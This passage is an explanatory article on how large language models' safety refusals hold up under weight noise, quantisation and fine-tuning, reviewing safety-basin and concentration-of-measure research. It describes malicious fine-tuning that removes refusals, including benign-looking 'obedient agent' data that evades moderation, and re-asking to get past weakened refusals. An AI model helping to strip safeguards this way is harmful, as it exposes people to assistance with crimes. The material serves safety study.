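# Whether a trained model's safety behaviour survives weight noise and fine-tuning

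## What it means for safety to survive a change of weights

A large language model computes its answers using a very long list of numbers, called its weights. Training sets the weights, and the model's behaviour depends on them, including whether it refuses to help with a bank robbery. Developers test that refusal with one set of weights. The weights then change when a customer trains the model further, an engineer rounds the numbers to save memory, or somebody sets out to remove all its refusals. Researchers who work on the robustness of safety to weight changes study how much of the tested behaviour remains after such a change, and whether anyone can prove in advance that it will remain.

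### Weights, refusal and fine-tuning

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units that pass signals to one another. A weight is the strength of one connection between units, and a small chat model has about eight billion weights. Together, the weights form a vector θ with d entries. A model is then a point in d-dimensional space, and any change to its weights moves it to another point.

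Developers train the weights θ in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, which gives it language and general knowledge but doesn't make it reliably refuse harmful requests. In later safety training, developers show the model harmful requests paired with refusals, or reward it for refusing and penalise it for complying, until it answers such requests with some version of "I can't help with that". The resulting safety behaviour is stored in ordinary weights, which later training can alter.

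Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a search for the change to the weights that makes the answers in the dataset as probable as possible, given their prompts. That objective has no term for refusal, so if the dataset contains only cookery questions, the procedure does not penalise a change that also weakens refusals.

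Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains fewer parameters: it freezes the original weights and learns a correction to some of the weight matrices, with each correction formed as the product of two thin matrices. A square matrix with 4,096 rows has 16.8 million entries, while two thin matrices of rank 16 have 131,072 in total. The low rank limits the directions in which the weights can change but not the size of the change, so a LoRA update is not necessarily small.

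One reason to alter a model after its safety training is to customise it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) mention in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that people adapt models for legal drafting, medical note-taking and minority languages. They also describe continual fine-tuning, in which developers keep a deployed model up to date by training each new version from the last. Compression changes the weights without new data. Quantisation rounds every weight to one of a few permitted values (sixteen if it uses four bits), and pruning sets some weights to zero.

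Users have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models, which anyone can download, specifically to disable their safeguards, according to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, a benchmark for such modifications, distinguish accidental from malicious tampering by intent. In both cases the weights have changed, and the question is how the model behaves with the new ones.

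### A model with two weights

To tell whether safety survived, we need to measure it. The safety score S(θ) is the share of a fixed set of harmful prompts that the model with weights θ handles safely. A judge, usually another language model, marks each answer safe or unsafe. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines its benchmark scores this way. The score depends on the choice of prompts and the strictness of the judge as well as on the model.

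The update Δ is the weights after a change minus the weights θ before it, so the changed model has weights θ + Δ. The size of the update is its Euclidean norm ‖Δ‖, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

The other terms are easiest to see in a model with only two weights. Suppose the model is given one harmful prompt and can either refuse or comply. The score for refusing is three times the first weight, the score for complying is four times the second, and the model does whichever scores higher. With θ = (3, 1), refusing scores 9 and complying scores 4, so the model refuses and S = 1. The margin is the gap between the chosen output's score and the next-highest score, which here is 9 − 4 = 5.

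How far can the weights move before the margin runs out? A step of length 1 changes the margin by at most √(3² + 4²) = 5. This figure is the margin's Lipschitz constant, L, the largest factor by which a function's output can change per unit of change in its input (the input here being the weights). In symbols, with m for the margin:

|m(θ + Δ) − m(θ)| ≤ L‖Δ‖

The margin is 5 and L is 5, so no update shorter than 5/5 = 1 can make the model comply. This argument is a certificate, which is a proof that a stated property holds for every update in a stated set. Its certified radius, the update size up to which the guarantee holds, is 1.

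The certificate is about the margin and could not have been about S directly, because S is a count and changes in jumps. In the toy model, an arbitrarily small step across the boundary takes S from 1 to 0, so S has no finite Lipschitz constant. Proofs about safety scores therefore have to use a smoother quantity, and much of the theory depends on the choice of that quantity.

### Three claims that sound alike

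Someone reports that a model's safety is "robust to weight changes of size R". The sentence could mean any of the following, where a harmless change is one that keeps S above a level fixed beforehand, say 0.95:

1. Most random changes of size R are harmless.
2. This particular update, which has size R, is harmless.
3. Every update of size up to R is harmless.

To apply weight noise, researchers usually add independent Gaussian noise to every weight. Its standard deviation, called the noise scale σ, sets the typical size of the change.

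The first claim can hold while the third fails, as an example with two weights shows. If R is 1.05, slightly more than the certified radius, and the direction of the step is random, the model still refuses in about 90% of directions. It complies in the rest, which lie within 18 degrees of the worst-case direction, (−0.6, 0.8), along which the margin falls fastest. A step of length 1.05 in the worst-case direction leads to the weights (2.37, 1.84), where refusal scores 7.11 and compliance 7.36.

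In two dimensions this works cleanly only when R is close to the certified radius; at twice that radius, a third of all directions fail. With more weights, R can be much larger. Suppose the model has 98 more weights that don't affect its answer, and we draw random updates of length 3, three times the certified radius. Fewer than one in a thousand makes the model comply, because a random update spreads its length over all hundred weights and puts little of it on the two that matter. But an update in the worst-case direction still needs a length of barely more than 1 to do so. Real models have billions of weights, so a test with random noise is very unlikely to come near such a direction, however many samples it uses.

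A large update can also be harmless. Adding (8, 6) to the original two weights is a step of length 10, ten times the certified radius, yet it raises both scores by 24 and leaves the margin at 5. An update outside a certified region is not guaranteed to be harmless, but it may be. If every update up to size R is harmless, then any particular update of that size is harmless, and so are random ones. But showing that a particular update or random updates are harmless does not show that every update is. Chen and colleagues measured capabilities, including safety, along random, fine-tuned and worst-case directions, and found that the results for fine-tuning fell between those for the other two.

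The relevant claim depends on who or what will change the weights. A developer who ships one compressed copy of a model needs only the second claim, for that copy, and can test it before release. The first claim is relevant to undirected damage, such as hardware faults and perhaps rounding, because random noise is a fair description of it. The publisher of an open-weight model has a harder problem, because strangers can update the model after release and may choose updates that make it harmful. For such models, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for worst-case risk assessment that includes malicious fine-tuning, which amounts to testing the third claim.

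The third claim cannot hold for updates of every size because, as Casper and colleagues point out, people can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data. The open question is whether the largest R for which anyone can prove the claim reaches the size of the updates that people make in practice.

### The fine-tuning results of 2023

Newer models have long since replaced those used in the experiments that made this a research problem. Qi and colleagues compiled 330 harmful instructions, thirty for each of eleven categories of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of every answer from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate is the share of answers rated 5. One minus that rate is a lenient safety score, since it counts an answer rated 4 as safe.

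The first experiment used Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with helpful answers, to fine-tune models for one epoch (a single pass through the data). The harmfulness rate of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 5.5% to 31.8%, or from 18 of the 330 answers to 105. Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model to which Meta had given extensive safety training, went from 0.3% to 16.1%. (Chen and colleagues mistakenly attribute the GPT-3.5 Turbo figures to Llama-2-7B.) Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage to safety, but extra epochs did not reliably add to it.

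Deliberate attacks needed far less data. Five epochs of training on ten harmful requests with compliant answers took GPT-3.5 Turbo from 1.8% to 88.8% for under 20 cents. (The starting rate differs from the one in the Alpaca test because the two used different system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a user's request.) The same ten examples took Llama-2-7b-Chat from 0.3% to 50.0% in five training steps. Another set of ten examples contained no harmful text but taught the model to present itself as an absolutely obedient agent. Ten epochs of training on that set took GPT-3.5 Turbo from 0% to 87.3%. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of those examples, so inspecting the training data would not have been enough to prevent the change.

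These results refute the second of the three claims for Qi and colleagues' updates, and the third for any R large enough to include one of them. They do not bear on the first, because those updates were not random. A model could pass every test with random noise and still lose its refusals after fine-tuning on ten examples.

Benign fine-tuning still weakens refusal in recent open-weight chat models. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found that LoRA training on Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 of their fine-tuned copies of seven models with 8 to 32 billion weights, raising compliance with harmful requests by a median of 22 percentage points. Training on mathematics word problems mostly did not weaken refusal. When asked for instructions on robbing a bank, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct began to give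 a plan after training on 1,600 Alpaca examples, but still refused after the same amount of training on word problems.

The choice of dataset also doesn't determine how safe a fine-tuned model will be. Cao and colleagues trained each model on each dataset three times, changing only the random seed, and the three copies differed in harmful compliance by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. A developer who has tested one fine-tuned copy has evidence for the second claim about that copy only, and would have to test the next one even if it came from the same data and recipe.

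## How refusals change along random, fine-tuned and worst-case directions

Testing one fine-tuned copy of a model gives its safety score at a single point in weight space. To see how the score changes on the way to that point and in other directions, researchers score many altered copies and plot the scores against the size of the change. They call this plot a landscape.

### How to plot a landscape

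A landscape plot begins with the choice of a direction v. The researcher adds a multiple α of v to the original weights, puts the full set of harmful prompts to the altered model, and repeats this for a series of multiples. The curve is

f(α) = S(θ + αv)

and the original model sits at α = 0. For the toy model with two weights, the curve along the worst-case direction stays at 1 until α reaches 1 and then falls to 0. Along (0.8, 0.6), where the scores for refusing and complying rise together, it never falls.

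A random direction consists of one Gaussian draw per weight. A fine-tuned direction is the weights of a fine-tuned copy minus the original weights, so α = 1 is the fine-tuned model and α = 0.5 is halfway to it. S changes in jumps, so it can't guide the search for a worst-case direction, and the researcher has to use a smoother quantity, such as the probability that the model assigns to a refusal. The true worst direction may be worse than the one the search finds.

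Testing 80 prompts at each of 20 points along one direction takes 1,600 answers and gives a curve. Varying the weights along two directions at once gives a surface, and a 20-by-20 grid of altered models takes 32,000 answers. These plots cover one or two dimensions of a weight space that has billions.

Values on the horizontal axis aren't always comparable between studies, because research groups scale their directions differently. Some add noise with the same σ to every weight, while others scale the noise to each layer, so that α = 0.1 means a change one tenth as long as the layer's weight vector. Converting between the two requires the root-mean-square size of the weights. If that is 0.02, which is plausible for models of this kind, α = 0.1 corresponds to σ = 0.002.

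### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) named the safety basin in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*. They took four open-weight chat models with seven or eight billion weights (Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Vicuna-7B-v1.5) and moved each one along random directions, with the noise scaled to each layer. At each point they gave the model the first 80 requests from AdvBench, a standard list of plainly harmful instructions, and searched the answers for refusal phrases. They counted an answer without such a phrase as a successful attack. One minus the attack success rate is therefore a safety score equal to the share of answers that contain a refusal phrase.

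In all four models, the attack success rate stayed about the same near the original weights, then rose sharply further out along random directions, which the researchers compare to a step function. They had some reason to expect no such flat region, because ten training examples can break a model's refusals, and that might have meant unsafe weights were close by in every direction. The pattern held with other safety datasets and other ways of judging the answers, and the flat region, or basin, was wider in a larger model.

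The plots are too coarse to show how steep the edge is. If the 20 steps run from α = −0.5 to α = 0.5, the range Peng and colleagues use elsewhere in the paper, neighbouring points are 0.05 apart. A decline spread over a twentieth of the weight vector's length would then look like a vertical drop.

To compare models, Peng and colleagues reduce each landscape to one number, called VISAGE. It is 100 minus the attack success rate in percent, averaged over α between −0.5 and 0.5 and over three random directions. They chose this range because the models were completely broken beyond it. Llama-2-7B-chat scores 85.3. Vicuna-7B-v1.5 scores 73.3 in one of the paper's tables and 77.4 in another.

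As written, the formula leaves out any point where every attack succeeds. Two basins with perfect refusal inside and none outside would therefore both score 100, even if one were twice as wide as the other. Peng and colleagues accordingly describe VISAGE as an average depth and leave a measure of width to future work. Later papers have interpreted it more broadly. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), for example, treats it as a measure of the basin's volume and averages over 100 directions instead of three. Using more directions makes the average steadier, but it still doesn't measure width.

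Peng and colleagues also propose that VISAGE predicts how much safety a model will lose in fine-tuning, but their evidence is thin. They fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-2-7B-chat and Vicuna on 10, 50 and 100 of Qi and colleagues' harmful examples. On the full list of 520 AdvBench requests, ten examples raised Llama-2's attack success rate from 0.2% to 85.2%, and Vicuna's from 2.5% to 89.2%. With 100 examples, the rates were 95.4% and 96.7%. Llama-2, which had the higher VISAGE score, was slightly safer each time, but they tested only two models, and both had lost nearly all their refusals.

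In the same experiment, Peng and colleagues saved Llama-2's weights after each of five epochs on the 100 harmful examples and plotted them on a plane through the original weights, producing a picture that later papers often repeat. Each epoch moved the model further from the original, until it left the basin. A second copy, trained on the same 100 examples plus 100 safe ones, stayed in the basin and kept its refusals, with an attack success rate of 0.2%. Peng and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning preserves safety as long as the model stays within the basin.

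In that plane the conclusion is nearly circular, because the basin is defined as the region where the model still refuses. The conclusion would be informative if "the basin" meant the wide, flat region along random directions, because one could measure that region first and then check whether an update fits inside it. But the conclusion could then be false, because an update much shorter than that region's width can still make the model comply.

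### Prompts shape the basin too

A model's basin depends on the text around the request as well as on the weights. Removing the default system prompt from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 lowered its VISAGE score from 74.1 to 20.8, while replacing that prompt with Llama-2's safety-minded one raised the score from 74.1 to 85.7. Llama-2-7B-chat's score fell only from 85.3 to 80.7 without its system prompt. Peng and colleagues also found that an older Vicuna model without a system prompt refused more often after small random changes to its weights.

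Noise also improved safety against jailbreak prompts that an attacker had optimised against one particular model. Peng and colleagues tried six such prompts known to have worked on Llama-2-7B-chat, and four still succeeded on the unaltered model. Slight random changes to the weights made the model markedly safer against them. Six prompts are very few, but one would expect this result from prompts tuned to one exact setting of the weights. A defender could add fresh noise before every answer, though Peng and colleagues point out that attackers could respond by optimising against many noisy copies at once.

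### Basins for other abilities

Peng and colleagues believed that the basin was specific to safety. When they tested mathematics, history and policy questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, accuracy was highest at the original weights and declined gradually in every direction. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* makes a stronger claim, that models are essentially either safe or unsafe, while their capabilities decline gradually.

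Chen and colleagues found basins for other abilities too. On their account, pre-training creates a broad basin of basic capability, and later fine-tuning creates smaller basins inside it for specific abilities such as mathematics, coding and safety. Adding noise therefore takes a model out of its safety basin while it can still write and reason. This fits what Peng and colleagues observed: their models still wrote fluently at noise levels where they had stopped refusing.

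For Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, Chen and colleagues report that the safety score stays at 1 until the noise multiplier reaches 0.001. This number multiplies standard Gaussian noise, so it equals the noise scale σ. A random update with σ = 0.001 changes every weight, so its length is close to σ√d, or about 87 for 7.6 billion weights.

They also found wider basins in larger models, in agreement with Peng and colleagues. The effect is stronger when measured by the length of the update instead of the noise scale σ. At the same σ, a random update to a model with four times as many weights is twice as long, so if the larger model tolerates the same σ, it tolerates twice the distance.

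The flatness inside a basin comes at least partly from how answers are scored. Chen and colleagues repeated the measurement using the likelihood that the model gave to the right answer, instead of marking each answer as a success or failure. The likelihood changed gradually with the noise, with no flat floor. As the noise grows, the model's preference for refusing shrinks, but the safety score doesn't change until another answer becomes more likely than the refusal. In the toy model, the margin falls steadily from 5 while S stays at 1.

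Peng and colleagues made their models deterministic, so that each one always gave its most likely continuation. Such a model still refuses every time, even if the probability of a refusal has dropped from 99% to 60%. A model that samples its answers at random, as deployed chatbots usually do, would comply in up to four tries out of ten. A safety score based on deterministic answers can therefore stay flat while refusals weaken considerably, and a user could get past the weakened refusals by repeating the request.

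Margins may also explain why Peng and colleagues saw no basin for exam questions. If noise reduces every prompt's margin at about the same rate, prompts whose margins start out large and similar will fail at about the same noise level, and the curve will have a flat floor and a steep edge. But if some margins start near zero, those prompts will fail at once and the curve will slope from the beginning. AdvBench requests are blatantly harmful, and a well-trained model probably refuses them all by a wide margin, whereas any exam contains questions on which the model only slightly prefers the right answer. If this explanation is right, a safety test made of borderline requests would also produce a curve that slopes from the beginning.

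### What a sample of directions can establish

A few curves along random directions are weak evidence, since the next direction might be bad. Chen and colleagues therefore draw many directions and apply the Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard method for estimating an unknown proportion from a count of successes and failures.

Suppose a researcher fixes the noise scale, draws 44 random directions independently, and finds that all 44 updates are harmless. If p is the share of all directions that are harmless, the chance of this result is p⁴⁴. That is about 0.0097 when p is 0.9, and even lower when p is smaller. The researcher can therefore state with 99% confidence that at least 90% of directions are harmless. This requires at least 44 draws, because 0.9⁴³ is about 0.0108, which is above the 0.01 threshold.

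The method also works when some directions fail. If k of n directions fail, the lower limit on p is the value at which the chance of k or fewer failures is exactly 1%. A single failure raises the number of directions needed for the same statement from 44 to 64. Showing that 99% of directions are harmless takes 459 directions without a failure, and showing that 99.9% are takes 4,603. None of these numbers depends on d, so 44 directions are as good a sample for a model with eight billion weights as for a much smaller one.

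The confidence level accounts only for chance in which directions were sampled, not for the choice of prompts or mistakes by the judge, and it applies only to the noise scale that the researcher used. The result does not cover the remaining tenth of directions, which could contain every update that an attacker would choose. It supports only the first of the three robustness claims, the one about random changes.

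The size is unclear in this case because the latest version of the paper, for the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, still gives three different noise scales. It gives 0.003 in one part of the main text, 0.01 in another part and in the appendix on the Clopper-Pearson test, and 0.03 at the end of that appendix. For a model with 7.6 billion weights, those scales correspond to random updates with lengths of about 260, 870 and 2,600.

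The largest value is hard to believe. If a typical weight is about 0.02, noise with σ = 0.03 is larger than the weights, and even 0.01 is half their size, the level at which Peng and colleagues found their models completely broken. All three values also exceed 0.001, the level up to which Qwen2.5-7B keeps a perfect safety score. A looser definition of "harmless" or a more robust model could explain some of the difference. Until Chen and colleagues settle the figure, it is safer to assume that the curve for a model of this size stays flat only up to about 0.001. Using 0.03 instead would overstate the basin's width thirtyfold when comparing it with the distance that a fine-tuning run covers.

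### Directions that someone has chosen

There is no basin along the worst-case direction. Chen and colleagues found that the ability they were measuring disappears abruptly there, after a step much shorter than the width of the basin along random directions. Their result shows the effect from the two-weight example in a real model.

Where a fine-tuning direction lies between these extremes depends on the data. Chen and colleagues compared training on data similar to what the model had already learned from, on Alpaca's everyday instructions, and on harmful examples. The harmful data gave a direction close to the worst case, while the two benign datasets gave gentler ones. Training in a gentler direction can still take the model out of the basin if it goes on long enough. Cao and colleagues used Alpaca too, and it weakened refusal in all 21 of their fine-tuned models.

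*AsFT* (2025), a paper on protecting safety during fine-tuning, makes a similar comparison with different reference directions. One is the alignment direction, which safety training produced, and the other is a harmful direction. The model stayed safe over a large range along the alignment direction but a much smaller one along the harmful direction. *AsFT* calls this a "narrow safety basin" and gives it a separate width for each direction. Another literature uses "basin" for a broad region, and both usages are accurate for the directions they describe.

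Chen and colleagues also moved the model's weights along a direction obtained by fine-tuning on insecure code (programs with security holes), then measured the basins around the new weights. The safety basin had narrowed, but the capability basin had not. A developer who checks a fine-tuned model with general benchmarks would not notice this. Even a safety test could miss it, because a model can still refuse every prompt when a smaller further change to its weights would be enough to make it stop refusing.

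### When noise and rounding weaken refusals

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aligned but Fragile* that small disturbances are enough to weaken refusals in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one of the four models in which Peng and colleagues found a basin. They cite *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails* (Shahani, Miandoab and Scheutz, 2025) in support.

The Shahani paper does not conflict with the basin results, because it adds noise to the model's activations and leaves the weights θ unchanged. Activations are the signals that pass between units while the model works on an answer. Adding noise to them tests whether refusal survives interference with the computation, but cannot show how wide a basin in weight space is.

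Liu and colleagues also tested activation noise, along with Gaussian noise on all the weights and two kinds of 4-bit quantisation. They used requests from HarmBench, another collection of harmful prompts, and judged the answers with HarmBench's own classifier, Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 3, and a search for a refusal phrase. They also recorded perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts ordinary text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely next words.

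The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The last three columns show the attack success rate according to each judge.

| Change | Perplexity | HarmBench classifier | Llama Guard 3 | No refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 10.7% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| Weight noise, σ = 1 | 10.4 | 14.7% | 11.0% | 16.3% |
| Weight noise, σ = 1.5 | 13.9 | 15.7% | 15.3% | 21.7% |
| Weight noise, σ = 2 | 20.8 | 16.7% | 22.3% | 28.3% |
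| 4-bit weights | 9.0 | 21.0% | 18.3% | 22.8% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 13.9 | 25.7% | 37.0% | 41.3% |
| Strongest activation noise | 22.3 | 23.3% | 62.7% | 56.0% |

The noise scales in the table can't be literal. Noise with σ = 1 would be far larger than the weights, which are a few hundredths, yet it raises the model's perplexity by only a quarter. Liu and colleagues call the noise absolute but state no unit. The numbers would make sense if the unit were thousandths. σ = 1 would then mean 0.001, which is right at the end of the flat range that Chen and colleagues found for Qwen2.5-7B. But the labels may not mean the same thing throughout the paper. For two nearly identical versions of Qwen2-7B, with the same perplexity before any noise, σ = 2 gives a perplexity of 22.5 in one table and 12.4 in another.

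Perplexity is a better guide to how strong the noise was. The weakest weight noise noticeably damaged the model's language ability but raised the attack success rate by only three or four percentage points. The published rates are consistent with a set of 300 prompts, so four points would be about twelve prompts. A change of that size would look almost flat on a landscape plot with an axis from 0 to 100. In Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the same nominal noise changed none of the three rates by more than two points.

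The models' initial refusal rates also differed. Peng and colleagues used blatant requests, almost all of which the models refused. Before any change, Llama-3 complied with about a tenth of Liu and colleagues' prompts, and Qwen2-7B with about three tenths. A test on which a model sometimes fails probably includes other prompts that it only just refuses, and noise would make it comply with those first. The two sets of results on weight noise are compatible, because refusals of obvious requests can hold steady up to some noise level while refusals of harder requests decline gradually from the start. Liu and colleagues' word "fragile" is a strong one for that gradual decline.

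In the quantisation results for Llama-3, rounding the weights to 4 bits barely affected perplexity, which rose from 8.3 to 9.0, but it roughly doubled the attack success rate according to two of the three judges and raised it by 70% according to the third. Weight noise with σ = 1 hurt the model's language more and its refusals less. The difference is even clearer when perplexity is the same. At a perplexity of 13.9, Llama Guard 3 judged 15.3% of attacks successful with weight noise and 37.0% with 4-bit weights and activations. Rounding the activations must account for some of the 37.0%, but the result for rounded weights alone shows that rounding can damage refusals out of proportion to its effect on language, so random noise is a poor approximation of rounding in this model.

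Qwen2-7B-Instruct behaved differently. Rounding its weights to 4 bits left the attack success rate unchanged under one judge and lowered it by two or three points under the other two. Rounding the activations as well raised perplexity from 7.6 to 3,232. The attack success rate was then 100% under the search for refusal phrases, 72% under Llama Guard 3 and 0% under HarmBench's classifier. A model with perplexity that high writes gibberish, which contains no refusals and no usable instructions for doing harm.

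Any landscape scored by refusal phrases can have the same problem. At large α, "fully compromised" could describe a model that helps with a bank robbery or one that no longer produces sentences. Peng and colleagues did check that their models were still fluent when the attack success rate was high, so their basin edge is not simply the point where language breaks down. Keyword matching can also mistake other text for a refusal. Llama-2's base model, which has had no safety training, sometimes repeated the system prompt that Peng and colleagues gave it, and the detector counted this as a refusal because the prompt contains refusal phrases.

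When noise is added to Llama-3's weights, the measured rise in harmful responses depends on the judge. Between no noise and σ = 2, the share of responses judged harmful rises by six points with the HarmBench classifier and by 14 and 15 points with the other two judges. In a copy that Liu and colleagues had given extra safety training, raising σ from 2 to 3 increased perplexity from 22 to 64. Over the same range, Llama Guard 3's rate rose from 10.7% to 38.0%, while the HarmBench classifier's fell slightly, from 12.0% to 11.3%. A researcher using only the HarmBench classifier would conclude that the safety basin extends to σ = 3, while one using only Llama Guard 3 would place its edge below σ = 3.

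## What concentration of measure proves about random noise

Chen and colleagues found that different random directions give nearly the same landscape curve, so they plot only one for each model. Concentration of measure explains why different draws of noise have such similar effects when each disturbs billions of weights. It also implies that at any noise scale where some noisy copies of a model are unsafe, most of the other copies have an unsafe model very close by.

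### Why many random numbers behave predictably

If you toss a coin a hundred times, the share of heads will usually be between 40% and 60%. With a million tosses, it will usually be between 49.9% and 50.1%. The individual tosses are as unpredictable as before, but their effects mostly cancel.

In the early 1970s the mathematician Vitali Milman, building on work by Paul Lévy, showed that this effect, called concentration of measure, extends far beyond simple averages. Any function of many independent random numbers is almost constant if it has a modest Lipschitz constant, which means it can't change much over a short distance.

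Aubrun (2020), in *Gaussian concentration*, a set of lecture slides, gives a version for spheres with explicit numbers. Take a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, and a function that changes by at most 1 per unit of distance along the surface. The share of the surface on which the function differs from its median by more than t is at most

exp(−(n − 1)t²/2)

An ordinary globe has n = 3, and for t = 0.1 the formula gives 0.99, so we learn almost nothing from it. With n = 7.6 billion, the number of weights in Qwen2.5-7B, and t = 0.0001, the formula gives about 3 in 10¹⁷.

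Latitude is one such function. On a globe, the band within a tenth of a radius of the equatorial plane covers a tenth of the surface. In 7.6 billion dimensions, a band a thousand times narrower covers practically the whole sphere. Any direction can serve as north, so a random direction is almost exactly at right angles to any direction chosen beforehand, including the one that would break a model's refusals.

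### The length of random noise

Gaussian noise has a length close to σ√d because its squared length is the sum of d squared entries, each of which averages σ².

With two weights, the length of the noise varies widely. A tenth of draws are shorter than 0.46σ and another tenth are longer than 2.15σ. But the relative standard deviation of the squared length is √(2/d), which is under 0.002% for 7.6 billion weights. The standard deviation of the length settles at about 0.7σ because, as Chen and colleagues note, the variance of the length of standard Gaussian noise approaches one half as d grows. For 7.6 billion weights and σ = 0.001, the length is 87.18, give or take 0.0007.

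*Asymptotically optimal private estimation under mean square loss* (2017), a paper on data privacy, includes a bound on the length of the noise. The chance that this length exceeds σ√d by tσ or more is at most exp(−t²/2), whatever d is. For t = 5, that is less than four in a million.

Noise at one scale therefore tests updates of one length. The noisy copies lie in a thin shell around the original model, so a researcher who uses σ = 0.001 will, in practice, never draw an update of length 3 or 30. Chen and colleagues measured a length of 3.14 for one fine-tuning run on Alpaca, and a random update of that length has a σ of 0.000036. That is 28 times smaller than the noise at which Qwen2.5-7B still had a perfect safety score. If fine-tuning moved the weights in a random direction, a run of that length would not weaken refusals.

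### How much of the noise reaches a sensitive subspace

Suppose that refusals depend on only a few directions. These directions span a k-dimensional sensitive subspace, as two directions span a plane. How much of a random update lies in that subspace?

Rotating Gaussian noise doesn't change its distribution, so we can rotate the axes until the subspace consists of the first k coordinates. Each of the d coordinates contributes an average of 1/d of the noise's squared length, so the subspace contains an average of k/d of it. This corresponds to a fraction √(k/d) of the length.

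For d = 7.6 billion weights and a subspace of k = 1,000 dimensions, k/d is about 0.00000013 and its square root is about 0.00036. A random update of length 3.14 therefore has a component of length about 0.0011 in the subspace. This length varies little between draws, with a standard deviation of about 2% of its value. A random update would need a length of about 2,760 to have a component of length 1 in the subspace.

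This is why random updates of length 3 so rarely broke the two-weight model with 98 idle weights. With k = 1 and d = 100, such an update typically has a component of 0.3 along the worst-case direction. Breaking the model requires a component of 1, which is more than three standard deviations from the mean.

This protection depends on k, which nobody knows for a real model. In *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026), Qi, Wu and colleagues provide some evidence that safety depends unusually heavily on a minority of weights. They estimated how much each weight affects safety by multiplying the rate at which a judge's probability of "safe" changes with the weight by the typical variation of such weights. They then added Gaussian noise to the top-ranked weights and, for comparison, to the same number of randomly chosen weights.

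In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, noise on the top 1% of weights raised the attack success rate on HarmBench from 15.3% to 59.1%, and noise on just the top 0.1% raised it to 42.4%. Noise on randomly chosen weights had little effect, giving 15.6% for a random 1% and 16.5% for a random 5%. The ranking used AdvBench prompts with Llama Guard 3 as the judge, while the test used HarmBench prompts with GPT-4o, so the result isn't an artefact of one test set.

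However, 1% of eight billion weights is 80 million. If the sensitive subspace had that many dimensions, the part of a random update that falls within it would have a tenth of the update's length, or 0.31 out of 3.14, which is nearly 300 times the figure for k = 1,000. The true subspace could have far fewer dimensions than the set of weights that contains it, but the experiment doesn't show how many fewer.

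Dilution also requires the noise vector's total length to be fixed. If the noise scale per weight is fixed instead, the noise's component in the subspace has length σ√k, however many other weights there are. Noise on every weight of Llama-3 would include noise on the critical 1%, so at the scale used in the experiment by Qi, Wu and colleagues, it would presumably break refusals too.

### A theorem about random updates

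In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) turn the projection argument into a theorem about lost safety. They measure safety as the average log-probability a model gives to a set of reference answers, such as refusals, and lost safety as the drop in that average after an update. Unlike S, this drop changes smoothly with the weights.

Their theorem has three main assumptions:

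- Near the starting point, the loss is quadratic: ½ΔᵀFΔ, plus an error of order ‖Δ‖³. Here F is a fixed matrix, the Fisher information matrix, which records how sharply the loss curves in each direction.
- The sensitive subspace is fixed. It consists of the k directions in which F curves most sharply.
- The update is Δ = ηg, where g is a unit vector drawn uniformly at random from all directions and η is a small enough length.

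The average loss is then

η²/(2d) × Tr(F) + an error of order η³

where Tr(F), the trace, is the sum of the curvatures in all d perpendicular directions. For a single random update, the loss is, with high probability, at most of order η² × (k/d) × λ, where λ is the sharpest curvature.

Suppose the loss curves equally sharply in k = 1,000 directions and not at all in the rest. In a model with d = 7.6 billion weights, an update confined to those directions then raises the loss d/k = 7.6 million times as much as a random update of the same length does on average.

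The quadratic form comes from a strong assumption that the original model already reproduces the reference answers with exactly the right probabilities. Its loss is then at a minimum, where the slope is zero and only curvature remains. A real model will have some slope left, but that alone wouldn't spoil the result for random updates, because the slope in a random direction is typically only 1/√d of the full slope, or about one part in 87,000.

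The second conclusion has a more serious gap. The proof by Springer and colleagues includes another term, for the sharpest curvature outside the subspace, which the theorem's wording omits. This term isn't multiplied by k/d. If every other direction curved a millionth as sharply as the sensitive ones, those directions together would contribute over seven times as much to the loss as the sensitive subspace. The conclusion therefore requires almost perfect flatness outside the subspace, and having a handful of sharp directions inside it isn't enough.

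To check for such a structure, Springer and colleagues estimated F separately for each module of two small models and found a few large curvatures followed by a steep decline. Each estimate used gradients from 100 safe answers, compressed to 4,096 dimensions. If each answer contributes one gradient, the resulting matrix can't have more than 100 nonzero curvatures, so the method itself produces some of the flatness. The steep decline among the first hundred curvatures is better evidence, but it doesn't show whether the billions of other directions are flat enough.

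The theorem gives no value for the largest permissible η either, so it can't be used to tell whether an update of length 3.14 is small enough. Springer and colleagues use it to illustrate what harmless fine-tuning would look like, but they reject it as a description of actual fine-tuning because training determines the update's direction and F changes along the way.

### How far one noisy copy can fall below the average

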